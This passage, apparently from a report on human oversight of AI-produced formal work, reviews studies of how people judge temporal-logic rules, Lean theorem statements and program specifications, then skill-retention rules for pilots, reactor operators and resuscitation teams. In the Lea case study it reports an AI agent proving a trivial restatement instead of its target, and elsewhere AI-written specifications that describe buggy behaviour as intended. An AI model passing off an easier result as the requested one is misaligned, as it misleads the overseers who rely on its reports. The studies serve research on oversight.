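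Neither STL experiment tested people again later. To find out whether the effects of training last, researchers would have to teach people over several weeks, tell them which verdicts were wrong and why, and test them a few months later on rules they had not seen. The study might also show whether experienced people benefit from different practice than beginners do.

### Reading, writing and matching

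Judging a rule combines several skills, which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested separately in *Little Tricky Logic*. The project began after two of the researchers attended a robotics talk with a short introduction to linear temporal logic (LTL). The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

The researchers asked people to translate a formula into English, write a formula for an English sentence, and decide whether a given trace satisfied a formula. The 2024 study used the same kinds of question with other groups, some of whom also answered questions about a version of LTL for finite traces.

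| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students on the logic course, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 22 computer science students, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 computer science students, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people at or linked to the research symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
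| 24 students on the same course, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so the rows are not directly comparable. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions, and part from the marking. "Red is on until green is on" is an acceptable translation of "red U green", even if the person who wrote it doesn't know exactly what "until" means in LTL. In the 2024 study, deciding whether a trace satisfied a formula was easier still, and the symposium group got only 8% of those questions wrong.

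These results are encouraging for overseers who will mostly read specifications that an AI has written. But reviewers must also imagine traces that a formula allows and nobody wants, which is harder than putting the formula into English. A person could correctly read F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue) as "at some point the blue light is on, and after that it is never on again" and still accept it as a definition of "exactly once", even though it also allows the light to be on earlier. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, some rules were already in English, and people still judged most of them wrongly.

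### A catalogue of misconceptions

Greenman and colleagues distinguish a mistake, which may be a slip, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about how the logic works. To tell the two apart, they had the 11 students in the 2022 group explain their reasoning aloud. They also sorted wrong answers into categories and added more categories in the later study. Five of the categories are listed below.

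| Misconception | What the person expects | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | "engine ⇒ F headlight" applies at every step | It applies only if the engine is on at the first step |
| Weak U | "x U y" allows y never to happen | y must happen eventually |
| Exclusive U | "motor U arrived" makes the motor stop on arrival | The motor may keep running |
| Spreading X | "X X X red" keeps the red light on for three steps | The light must be on three steps from now, and may be off before that |
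| Implicit Prefix | "F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue)" refers to the first time the light comes on | It can refer to a later time |

Some of these come from ordinary English. "The motor is on until the robot reaches its destination" strongly suggests that the motor then stops, so a reviewer may approve "motor U arrived" without noticing that the formula allows the motor to keep running. Nine of the 11 students who explained their reasoning and two of the 29 researchers showed the Weak U misconception when reading formulas.

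Changing the notation can remove some errors without any training. In the modelling language Alloy, the operator for "next" was called "after", and people wrote "red after (not red)", as they would in English. Alloy accepted this because it treated the space before "after" as an implicit "and", which gave the formula a meaning they had not intended. The researchers renamed the operator in their later surveys, and Alloy's board agreed that a space should no longer mean "and".

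Greenman and colleagues built their catalogue by having two people classify answers by hand. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (2026) partly automates the search for patterns. Its patterns for modal logic, a logic of what is necessary and possible, account for 79% of 12,482 pairs of formulas. A person still has to decide which patterns are useful to learners, and in this study an educator checked all the more common ones.

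If reviewers share a misconception, adding a second reviewer may not help much. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of faults. If they miss faults independently, both will miss only 9%, but if they miss the same faults, both will miss 30%. The audience at the robotics talk was roughly in the second case.

### Years of experience with Z

An older set of experiments used Z, a notation that describes what is true before and after each operation in a program. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, reports four experiments with 120 people in total. All of them had training in logic and knew some Z, with an average of 4.6 years' experience using it.

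In one task, the rule was that a nuclear reactor's system does not report "OK" if the coolant is above its maximum temperature. One can conclude nothing about the temperature from a missing "OK", because something else may be wrong with the reactor. On the hardest versions of this kind of problem, up to 45% of people drew a conclusion that didn't follow. But they were right 98% of the time when they only had to apply a rule forwards, for example from a high temperature to the missing "OK".

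In the experiment on "if … then" rules, people scored 90% with realistic material and 79% with coloured shapes. On many tasks in the other experiments, however, people did better with abstract material. A familiar setting can help a reviewer notice an absurd result, as it did when a calculator gave a grandmother's age as 114. But it can also lead the reviewer to rely on what they already know, about reactors for example, and overlook what the specification permits.

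People with more years of Z experience were more accurate in the "if … then" experiment, with a correlation of 0.41. Vinter (1998) also concludes in *Evaluating formal specifications* that experience or expertise affects how people reason about specifications. According to Siu and colleagues' account of this research, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

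This correlation fits the idea that people learn to judge specifications by working with them for a long time, but it may also be that people who are good at logic are more likely to keep using Z. The experiments also don't show what the experienced people had been doing. Someone may learn much more from five years of writing specifications and finding their faults than from five years of approving them.

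Experience did not prevent errors either. In a small pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English, although they were all experienced software engineers and knew that the researchers were studying their errors. Vinter and colleagues warn that peer review may miss errors that many people make.

### Turning misconceptions into practice questions

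The LTL Tutor, a free website, uses the catalogue of LTL misconceptions to help people practise. It is for people who already know some logic and have met LTL briefly. Learners either choose the formula that matches an English sentence or decide which traces satisfy a formula. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues describe the tutor in a 2025 paper, *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*.

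To create a question, the software generates a random formula and translates it into English using fixed rules. It then makes wrong answers by changing the formula in ways that match known misconceptions, a method called conceptual mutation. For example, the formula G(engine ⇒ F headlight) means that whenever the engine is on, the headlight must be on at that moment or later.

| Wrong answer | How the software makes it | Misconception |
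|---|---|---|
| engine ⇒ F headlight | Removes "always" | Implicit G |
| G(engine ⇒ headlight) | Removes "eventually" | Implicit F |
| F(engine ⇒ headlight) | Removes "eventually" and replaces "always" with it | Bad State Quantification |

The software could also make wrong answers by changing symbols at random, but few people would choose them. For example, G(engine ∧ F headlight) requires the engine to be on at every step, which the sentence plainly doesn't mean. If someone did choose it, a teacher would learn little about why. But a learner who chooses "engine ⇒ F headlight" has probably forgotten that a formula without G applies only to the first step.

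After a wrong answer, the tutor shows how the chosen formula differs from the correct one and gives a trace that satisfies only one of them. Once a learner has made five mistakes, it also explains her most likely misconception in general terms. It estimates this from her earlier answers, giving more weight to recent ones, and gives her more questions on the same idea.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 of them (23%) wrong. Implicit G accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other misconception. So people still make the mistakes in the catalogue, but the 23% is a poor measure of their skill, because the average user answered only about nine questions and the tutor adjusts its questions to people's weaknesses.

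The 2025 paper does not test whether people learn from the tutor. *Eventually, Understanding*, a March 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, examines this by modelling how the chance of a correct answer changes as learners answer more questions, allowing for differences between learners and between formulas. This can detect improvement within the tutor, but it can't establish that the tutor caused it, because many users are taking a course at the same time and those who struggle may stop early. A randomised trial with a test several weeks later would be more convincing, especially if the test included formulas that the tutor had not generated.

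The learner also has one advantage over a real reviewer, because she knows that one of the options is right and can compare them to see how they differ. A reviewer usually has only a single draft, which may be wrong. Near misses like the tutor's could still be good practice material for reviewers, and could serve as seeded errors in a test.

### Letting people judge traces instead

One could conclude that most people should not have to judge formulas at all. The same talk describes software that takes several candidate formulas, possibly from an AI, and finds traces that satisfy some of them but not others. It shows these traces to a person, who says which ones fit what she wants, and then eliminates the formulas that conflict with her answers.

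For the blue light, the software might show a trace in which the light is on, off, on again and then off forever. Someone who has never seen LTL can say that this is not "exactly once", and that answer rules out the faulty formula. In one study, participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL classified a median of 8 traces when there were three candidate formulas and 13 when there were nine.

This method uses a skill that people already have and makes them consider unwanted behaviour they might not have imagined. If it works as well on real systems, overseers could spend less time learning notation and more time deciding what they want. But a trace from a real system may involve hundreds of variables instead of one light, which may make it much harder to judge whether the trace is acceptable. The method can also reveal mistakes only where the candidates differ, so it will not expose a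 requirement that all of them omit.

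## Reviewing specifications and theorem statements written by AI

People in the temporal-logic experiments often misjudged short rules, and in some experiments they leaned towards approving them. Mathematicians and programmers now face a similar task with longer texts, because AI systems write theorem statements and program specifications as well as proofs. Software can check the proofs, so people mainly have to judge whether the statements and specifications mean what they should.

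### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a language for writing mathematics and programs in a form that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, unless Lean has a bug.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The everyday check is to look for two blue ticks beside a theorem, which mean that the kernel has accepted its proof. But the ticks appear even if the proof relies on an earlier theorem that uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes such gaps. A stricter check uses a tool that replays the stored proofs through the kernel, in case some code bypassed it. The strictest check is for untrusted proofs, including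 unreviewed AI proofs. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and a tool called Comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

Even Comparator can't check whether the person wrote the right statement, and a statement's meaning depends on every definition it uses. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, gives an example. One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1, but it required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has coefficients for the powers above its highest term. These are all zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

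No polynomial has odd coefficients under that definition, so one could prove that all such polynomials have any property, and the kernel would accept the proof. The contributors fixed the definition by considering only powers up to the polynomial's degree.

### A correct proof of an easier problem

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's math problems. Lean accepted the proof. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the Lean statement was right.

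Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then explained that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two problem collections in 1997. The harder one came from a 1996 paper, and Aristotle's proof apparently didn't help with it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 too, but stated it incorrectly.

A reviewer who compared the Lean statement only with the 1997 text could have approved it. To see the problem, they had to know the earlier paper, or be suspicious enough of a short proof to look for it. The Lean statement had also contained an unintended assumption, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but the proof didn't use it.

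Unfaithful statements are fairly common. Contributors to the DeepMind collection have corrected 291 of them. In 48% of these, the writer had misrepresented the source, for example by dropping an assumption. In another 35%, the writer had overlooked how Lean treats some type or operation, as with the polynomials. Writers can make the same mistake with subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Most of the rest arose because the source left a convention unstated or contained an error.

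Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection, but an audit of 100 statements from its first tagged release found 14 that didn't match their sources. Three were weaker than intended, four were impossible to prove, and seven differed in minor ways.

The gap can be much larger when an AI writes the statements. In *From 67% to 97%* (2026), a self-published note, the GitHub user igorrivin reports giving Aristotle 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. It produced checked proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the book's meaning.

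One safeguard is to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, the Lean version used the statement from the DeepMind collection and changed only technical details such as notation. Other people had written that statement, so readers had less reason to fear that someone had adjusted it to suit the proof.

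### One reviewer and 300 specifications

The most detailed evidence on reviewing AI-written program specifications comes from *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers had AI models write two versions of each Lean specification for exercises from LeetCode, a programming website. One version stated what a correct output is, and the other was a program that could check outputs on test cases. AI agents also tried to prove that the two versions always agreed.

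The specifications had already passed the tests and review by several AI judges. One of the researchers, experienced with Lean, then compared 300 of the problems with their descriptions, without AI help. To record an error, the reviewer had to supply a corrected file and a test case that exposed the error. Together, the review and the proof attempts revealed 14 specification errors.

| What revealed the error | Specification errors |
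|---|---|
| Review only | 9 |
| Review and proof attempts | 3 |
| Proof attempts only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the review caught, the agents had proved that the two versions agreed, but both were wrong in the same way. Neither version matched the description, and further proving would not have revealed this.

One of the errors that the reviewer missed was about brackets. The specification had the form "for every i, i < n → A ↔ B", where the arrow means "if … then" and the double arrow means "exactly when". Suppose the task is to mark the even numbers in a list of n numbers, with positions counted from 0. The writer intends the following:

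- For every i, if i < n, then (position i is marked exactly when it holds an even number).

But Lean groups the symbols differently:

- For every i, (if i < n, then position i is marked) exactly when position i holds an even number.

When i = n, the position is just past the end of the list. The part in brackets is true, because an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. The other side is false, because there is no number at that position and so it doesn't hold an even number. The rule therefore fails for this i. Since the rule has to hold for every i, the specification rejects every possible output, including the correct one.

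The tests didn't catch this because they ran only the other version. The reviewer probably read the formula the way the writer meant it. An editor that displayed all the brackets would make such errors much easier to see, so people can partly leave this part of reading to software.

These results come from one reviewer, who also co-wrote the paper. Someone who had helped to design the specifications would know what errors to look for, but might share the designers' assumptions. A different reviewer might have found many more errors or many fewer. We also don't know how many errors remain, because nobody planted errors to measure how many the reviewer would catch. The proof attempts exposed five errors, three of which the reviewer had already found, but five cases are too few to estimate a detection rate.

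The researchers confirmed errors in about 10% of the easy problems and 5% of the hard ones, counting errors in the programs as well. The hard problems may have had fewer errors, or their errors may have been harder to spot.

The researchers also trained models to write specifications. Two people reviewed 100 specifications that the automatic checks had accepted, and they agreed on all 20 they both read. Ten of the 100 were faulty, all because they left out a limit on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer would fit in 32 bits. Random testing had missed these errors because random inputs rarely came near the missing limits.

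Leaving out a limit on the input is usually less dangerous than leaving out a requirement on the output, because omitting an input limit makes the program handle more cases. The reviewers also had a written description that contained the missing limits. An overseer whose request was incomplete would have no complete description to compare the specification with.

Programmers can't assume a program is correct because it passes a specification that an AI wrote after seeing the program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 903 incorrect C programs along with the requirements. Some of the resulting specifications were too weak to expose the bug, and others described the buggy behaviour as intended.

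### What mathematicians check and what they delegate

Mathematicians who work with AI in Lean tend to delegate the proofs and check the statements. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote Lean code with an AI assistant's help and reviewed the statements themselves. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a more formal procedure, in which the team kept the main theorem statements apart from the proofs so that a reviewer could read them without following what the agents had done. If someone corrected a shared statement, the reviews that depended on it had to start again.

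Patel, Arturi and colleagues built a similar rule into the software they describe in *Lea* (2026). The software can mark a theorem as "verified" when the proof passes its checks, but only a mathematician can mark it as "audited", meaning that the statement means what its author intended. The software removes the mark if anyone changes the statement or anything it depends on.

In one case study, a mathematician guided an AI system to a proof about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Most of the 28 messages confirmed a definition or an approach that the AI had suggested. Near the end, an agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier result instead of its target, and the mathematician had to correct it.

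Some projects also use AI for part of the review. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), an AI reviewer compares each Lean statement with the source before other agents start proving it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) describes a project that combined a mathematical review with automatic checks for shortcuts, such as an assumption that already contains the conclusion.

AI reviewers can miss errors that a person finds. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three incorrect statements in statistical learning theory that passed several rounds of an AI's own checks. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rereading a statement when an AI repeatedly fails to prove it. This will catch false statements, but not ones that are too weak, because those are easier to prove than the right ones.

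Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, asked mathematics students and researchers what they wanted to delegate to AI. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer, 70% wanted it to automate core parts of translating proofs into Lean. Two-thirds wanted to keep creative or strategic control, and 15% never wanted to use AI.

In one experiment, seven people each translated six theorems and proofs, three with AI tools and three without. Access to the tools raised the chance of getting both the statement and the proof right by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. Five of the seven did most of the work themselves and used AI to find existing results or complete lines of code. One participant with little experience left nearly everything to AI and got only one of the six problems right.

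These preferences and habits date from before coding agents became popular, and people may delegate much more now. The projects show that mathematicians consider the statement their responsibility, but none measured how reliably people judge statements.

### Assisted success in Dafny

A small experiment with Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to their code, also found that AI helps people finish formal work. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, tested seven master's students who had used Dafny for six weeks. Each student was given six programs and had to add a specification and whatever else Dafny needed to verify the code. They did three with an AI tool and three by hand. The students were split into two groups, and the programs that one group did with the tool were the ones the other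 did by hand.

| | With the AI tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 85.7% | 42.1% |
| Average time | 6.2 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

Seven students and 42 tasks are enough to suggest that the tool is useful, but the study doesn't show that anyone learned from it, because nobody tested the students without the tool afterwards. The Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot also did better while they had it, then did worse in the exam.

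The students' task was also easier than an overseer's because each program came with tests that only a correct specification would pass. Somebody else had already decided what the program should do, so a student could accept the AI's specification without judging whether it captured that intention.

### Asking about behaviour instead of formulas

The case for letting overseers judge examples instead of formulas also applies outside temporal logic. Even experts overlook faults in specifications that anyone could see in an example. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, and no item to appear twice. As with the sorting specifications, an empty list meets these requirements, even when the two lists share elements.

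Software found the fault by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered ones. A person doesn't need logic to see that the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 have elements in common.

TiCoder does for programs what the blue-light software does for formulas. It has an AI write several programs for the same request, then asks the user about an input on which they disagree. If the user requests the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. Lahiri summarises a study of 15 professional developers in which TiCoder raised the rate of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement was far larger than people got from drawing robot paths.

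*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) also has users judge traces, but its program considers every formula up to a certain size that fits the examples so far, rather than a handful of candidates.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point, the program's best guess requires only that every pickup have a later delivery. To compare this guess with a stricter formula, the program shows the user the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver. The sequence satisfies the guess because a delivery follows both pickups, but the robot has picked up a second object before delivering the first. The user rejects the sequence, and the program drops its guess. It finds the right formula after 16 answers, with the help of one hint in plain English.

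The program found all 36 formulas in the researchers' tests when it compared every candidate. It needed fewer than seven answers on average beyond an initial ten, even though it sometimes chose among 5.1 million candidates. If this works as well with people, an overseer could get a precise specification without reading a formula.

### Requirements that no example raises

Roy and Huang's tests used a simulated user who already knew the right formula and always answered correctly. A person would make mistakes, and one wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right formula. Some questions may also have no obvious answer. In the robot example, the simulated user rejects a sequence in which pickup and delivery happen in the same step. A real user might accept that sequence or might never have considered the possibility. TiCoder at least lets people answer "undefined".

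More seriously, these systems, like the blue-light software, can't expose a requirement that every candidate omits. The robot's formulas cover pickups and deliveries, but not rooms. If each object had to go to a particular room, the user could answer all 16 questions correctly and still get a formula that allows the robot to deliver everything to the wrong room.

Another AI might notice what is missing, but only if it knows the relevant rule. Zietsman (2026) planted five errors that broke professional conventions and had four AI systems review each piece of code five times. All four found the error in an electricity bill every time, but none ever noticed that a hospital program broke a rule about which diagnosis codes can be listed first.

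Zietsman's written scenarios, which state what should happen in a given situation, caught all five errors. The comparison was unfair because the scenarios targeted errors whose location was already known, and a scenario can catch only what its writer has thought of. The experiment is too small and contrived to show how often AI misses such rules, but many organisations have unpublished rules that an AI could learn only from the people who work there.

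Labelling examples also takes knowledge of the subject, though not of logic. One of Zietsman's errors swapped the minimum fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft, which should be 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. Suppose a program asks whether a jet may plan to land with 30 minutes of fuel left. Anyone can understand the question, but someone who assumes that larger aircraft need a larger reserve will say no and confirm the error. Three of the four AI systems missed this error, and one repeatedly stated that the swapped values were correct.

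People also have to think about what a specification shouldn't require. One of Faria and colleagues' programs was supposed to return any position where a value occurs in a list, but the AI's specification required the first one. Ordinary tests passed because the first position is always an acceptable answer. The researchers exposed the fault with a test stating that the program need not return the first position, but someone had to think of writing that test.

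Overseers may therefore be able to do much of their work without fluent notation, as long as they know the subject and can think of situations that nobody has mentioned. But if a system always chooses the examples, overseers get no practice in thinking of their own. To find out whether this matters, researchers could have one group label examples for several months while another group writes them. Both groups could then review requests that lack an important requirement and say what they would add.

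## Required practice for pilots, reactor operators and resuscitation teams

An airline pilot can go years without a serious instrument failure, and many nurses seldom treat a cardiac arrest. Pilots, nurses and nuclear reactor operators all need skills that their everyday work hardly exercises, so their professions require practice or tests at set intervals. The evidence behind those intervals, and behind the rules on what counts as practice, is uneven.

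### Hand control and thinking in the cockpit

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported an experiment in which pilots learned to fly by instruments, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

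Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator. In one part of the test, the pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows what control movements to make. Only two said they ever practised this way, but the group did fairly well. While arriving at the airport, the pilots went off course on 1 of 48 assignments and strayed from their assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 for speed when the automation was on.

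The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg of the route. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors that the researchers recorded.

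The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified a fault, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five didn't check the cockpit's other altimeters and left their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator failed, only nine identified the problem.

The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. A comparison this small could also easily miss a moderate benefit.

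The study had no earlier scores and no comparison group, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. Navigating by beacon may always have been harder for them than holding a course. But Mengelkoch and colleagues first trained their pilots to a known standard, and found the same difference between control skills and thinking skills.

Pilots are supposed to follow along while the computer navigates, which might keep them in practice. To see whether they did, Casner and colleagues asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more mind-wandering made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have stopped following the computer's work closely and so lost their navigation skills. This is plausible, but people who are generally inattentive would also make more errors, however much they had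 practised.

### Recent practice and total experience

Long experience is a poor substitute for recent flying. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. When the autopilot failed shortly before landing in the simulator, seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences. The captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers'.

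The captains were about 20 years older, flew a much heavier aircraft, and had focused more on decision-making than on manual flying in their latest training sessions. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated the effect of rank from that of route type by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, with separate groups of captains and first officers for short-haul and long-haul routes. Route type was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

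The airline had not assigned pilots to routes at random, so the study doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the difference. But selecting participants at random was a strength, because volunteers for a test of manual flying are probably more confident than average. The study measured fine control of the aircraft, not navigation or diagnosis.

### Practising without feedback

Volz (2018) tested a thinking skill from aviation in the thesis *Cognitive skill degradation*. In interviews, pilots said they used software for exact calculations but made rough estimates themselves to check its answers. They thought novices were more likely to trust the software and overlook a mistyped number.

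Volz then taught 59 students who had never planned a flight to calculate headings, flight times and fuel use with an E6-B, a manual flight calculator. They had to complete a practice test without errors before starting. There were five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 students finished. One group always used the manual calculator, one alternated between it and a tablet version, and one used the tablet for the three middle sessions.

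| Correct answers when working by hand | First session | Third session | Fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73% | 53% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 45% | 47% |
| Tablet in the middle three sessions | 78% | – | 37% |

The tablet group's score fell significantly more than the score of the group that always worked by hand, but the tablet group had started slightly higher, and the final scores did not differ significantly. The tablet group also found the last session harder and spent about 10 minutes on it, compared with 7 for the group that always worked by hand.

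The score of the group that never used the tablet dropped to 53% by the second session, two weeks after the first, and practice never brought it back up. Volz deliberately gave the students no feedback, so someone who had started using the wrong scale on the calculator could repeat the mistake every fortnight. The scores show that people can practise regularly without keeping up their accuracy. These students had just learned the method, though, so an experienced pilot might forget at a different rate.

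### Three landings in 90 days

eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires US airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, either in the air or in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more, supervised by a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing that uses the airport's radio guidance down to the lowest permitted height. The check pilot has to certify that the pilot is proficient and can ask for additional manoeuvres first.

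The rule sets a low minimum. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study were making about ten landings every 90 days, and a quarter of them still strayed beyond the licensing limits. The rule also doesn't require pilots to navigate without the computer or diagnose a failed instrument, the skills Casner and colleagues found weakest.

For the rest of the flight, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied largely on advice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, for example when their workload was low. In 2017, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* suggested that pilots should sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. It told airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them. The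 agency wanted captains to decide when manual flying was safe, considering weather, traffic and fatigue.

When pilots are advised to fly by hand but given no quota, nobody may know whether they follow the advice. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide data to check this. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

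Even formal tests may not measure how well pilots fly unaided. The auditors noted that the requirements allowed varying levels of automation. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told them that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can". By then the FAA had decided to require more manual flying in simulator training, including manual departures and arrivals and recovery from stalls, but airlines did not have to comply until 2019.

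Asking pilots how often they fly by hand is not a reliable alternative. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but their average scores on basic instrument flying were below the FAA's standard. They may have overstated how much they practised, or practised with the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think following the flight director's cues probably doesn't keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp.

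### Shifts and tests for reactor operators

US reactor operators must meet stricter rules, which Gan and Gan summarise. To keep an active licence, an operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, which averages between four and five hours a week. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

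Operators also have to pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Ordinary shifts can keep them familiar with the plant's equipment and procedures but may not include an emergency, and Bainbridge argued that monitoring alone would not preserve the skill of taking over. On a simulator, operators can practise responding to events that almost never happen in a well-run plant.

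The rules are reasonably designed, but their existence isn't evidence that they work. Gan and Gan offer no evidence that seven shifts are enough, or that six would be too few. They also note that none of the evidence they review, from nuclear power or elsewhere, shows whether changing the amount of practice changes how well people later detect errors without help.

### Short refreshers in resuscitation

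Resuscitation researchers have tested the interval between training sessions. Basic life support consists mainly of chest compressions and rescue breaths. Advanced life support adds decisions, such as identifying the heart rhythm and choosing between drugs and an electric shock. In the United States, certificates for both usually last two years.

Many people lose the skill long before then. *Evaluation of staff's retention of ACLS and BLS skills* (Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce, 2008) tested nurses in the year after their training. On the basic life support test, 63% passed at three months and 58% at 12 months. On the advanced test, only 30% passed at three months and 14% at 12 months. This resembles the pilots' pattern, in which thinking skills fade faster than skill at handling the controls, but the advanced test also has more steps to get wrong.

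Some emergency skills last longer. Boet and colleagues (2011) found that anaesthetists who practised opening an emergency airway through the neck in a single realistic simulation kept the skill for at least a year. That is one well-defined procedure, whereas a team treating a cardiac arrest has to keep reassessing the patient and choosing what to do next.

In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise chest compressions at different intervals for a year. The sessions were short, and a manikin gave immediate feedback. "Excellent" performance meant getting at least 90% of compressions right on depth, rate and release.

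| Practice interval | Excellent performance after a year |
|---|---|
| Every month | 58% |
| Every three months | 26% |
| Every six months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly best, by a margin large enough to matter to a hospital. But the people who practised monthly had also practised more in total and more recently, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from spacing. To isolate spacing, researchers would have to give everyone the same number of sessions at different intervals and test everyone equally long after the last one.

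That distinction may not matter much to an employer choosing between monthly and annual sessions. It matters more to someone who has a fixed amount of time, such as four hours a year, and must choose between one afternoon and monthly 20-minute sessions. The trial also tested a physical skill that a manikin can score immediately. Monthly practice might be too infrequent for a difficult judgement, or more than an expert needs.

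### What the rules count

| Requirement | What it counts | Evidence for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Repetitions | Indirect: recent practice predicts manual control |
| 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter | Time | None in Gan and Gan's review |
| Annual operating test for reactor operators | Tested performance | None in Gan and Gan's review |
| Resuscitation certificate, usually renewed every two years | Tested performance | Evidence suggests the interval is too long |

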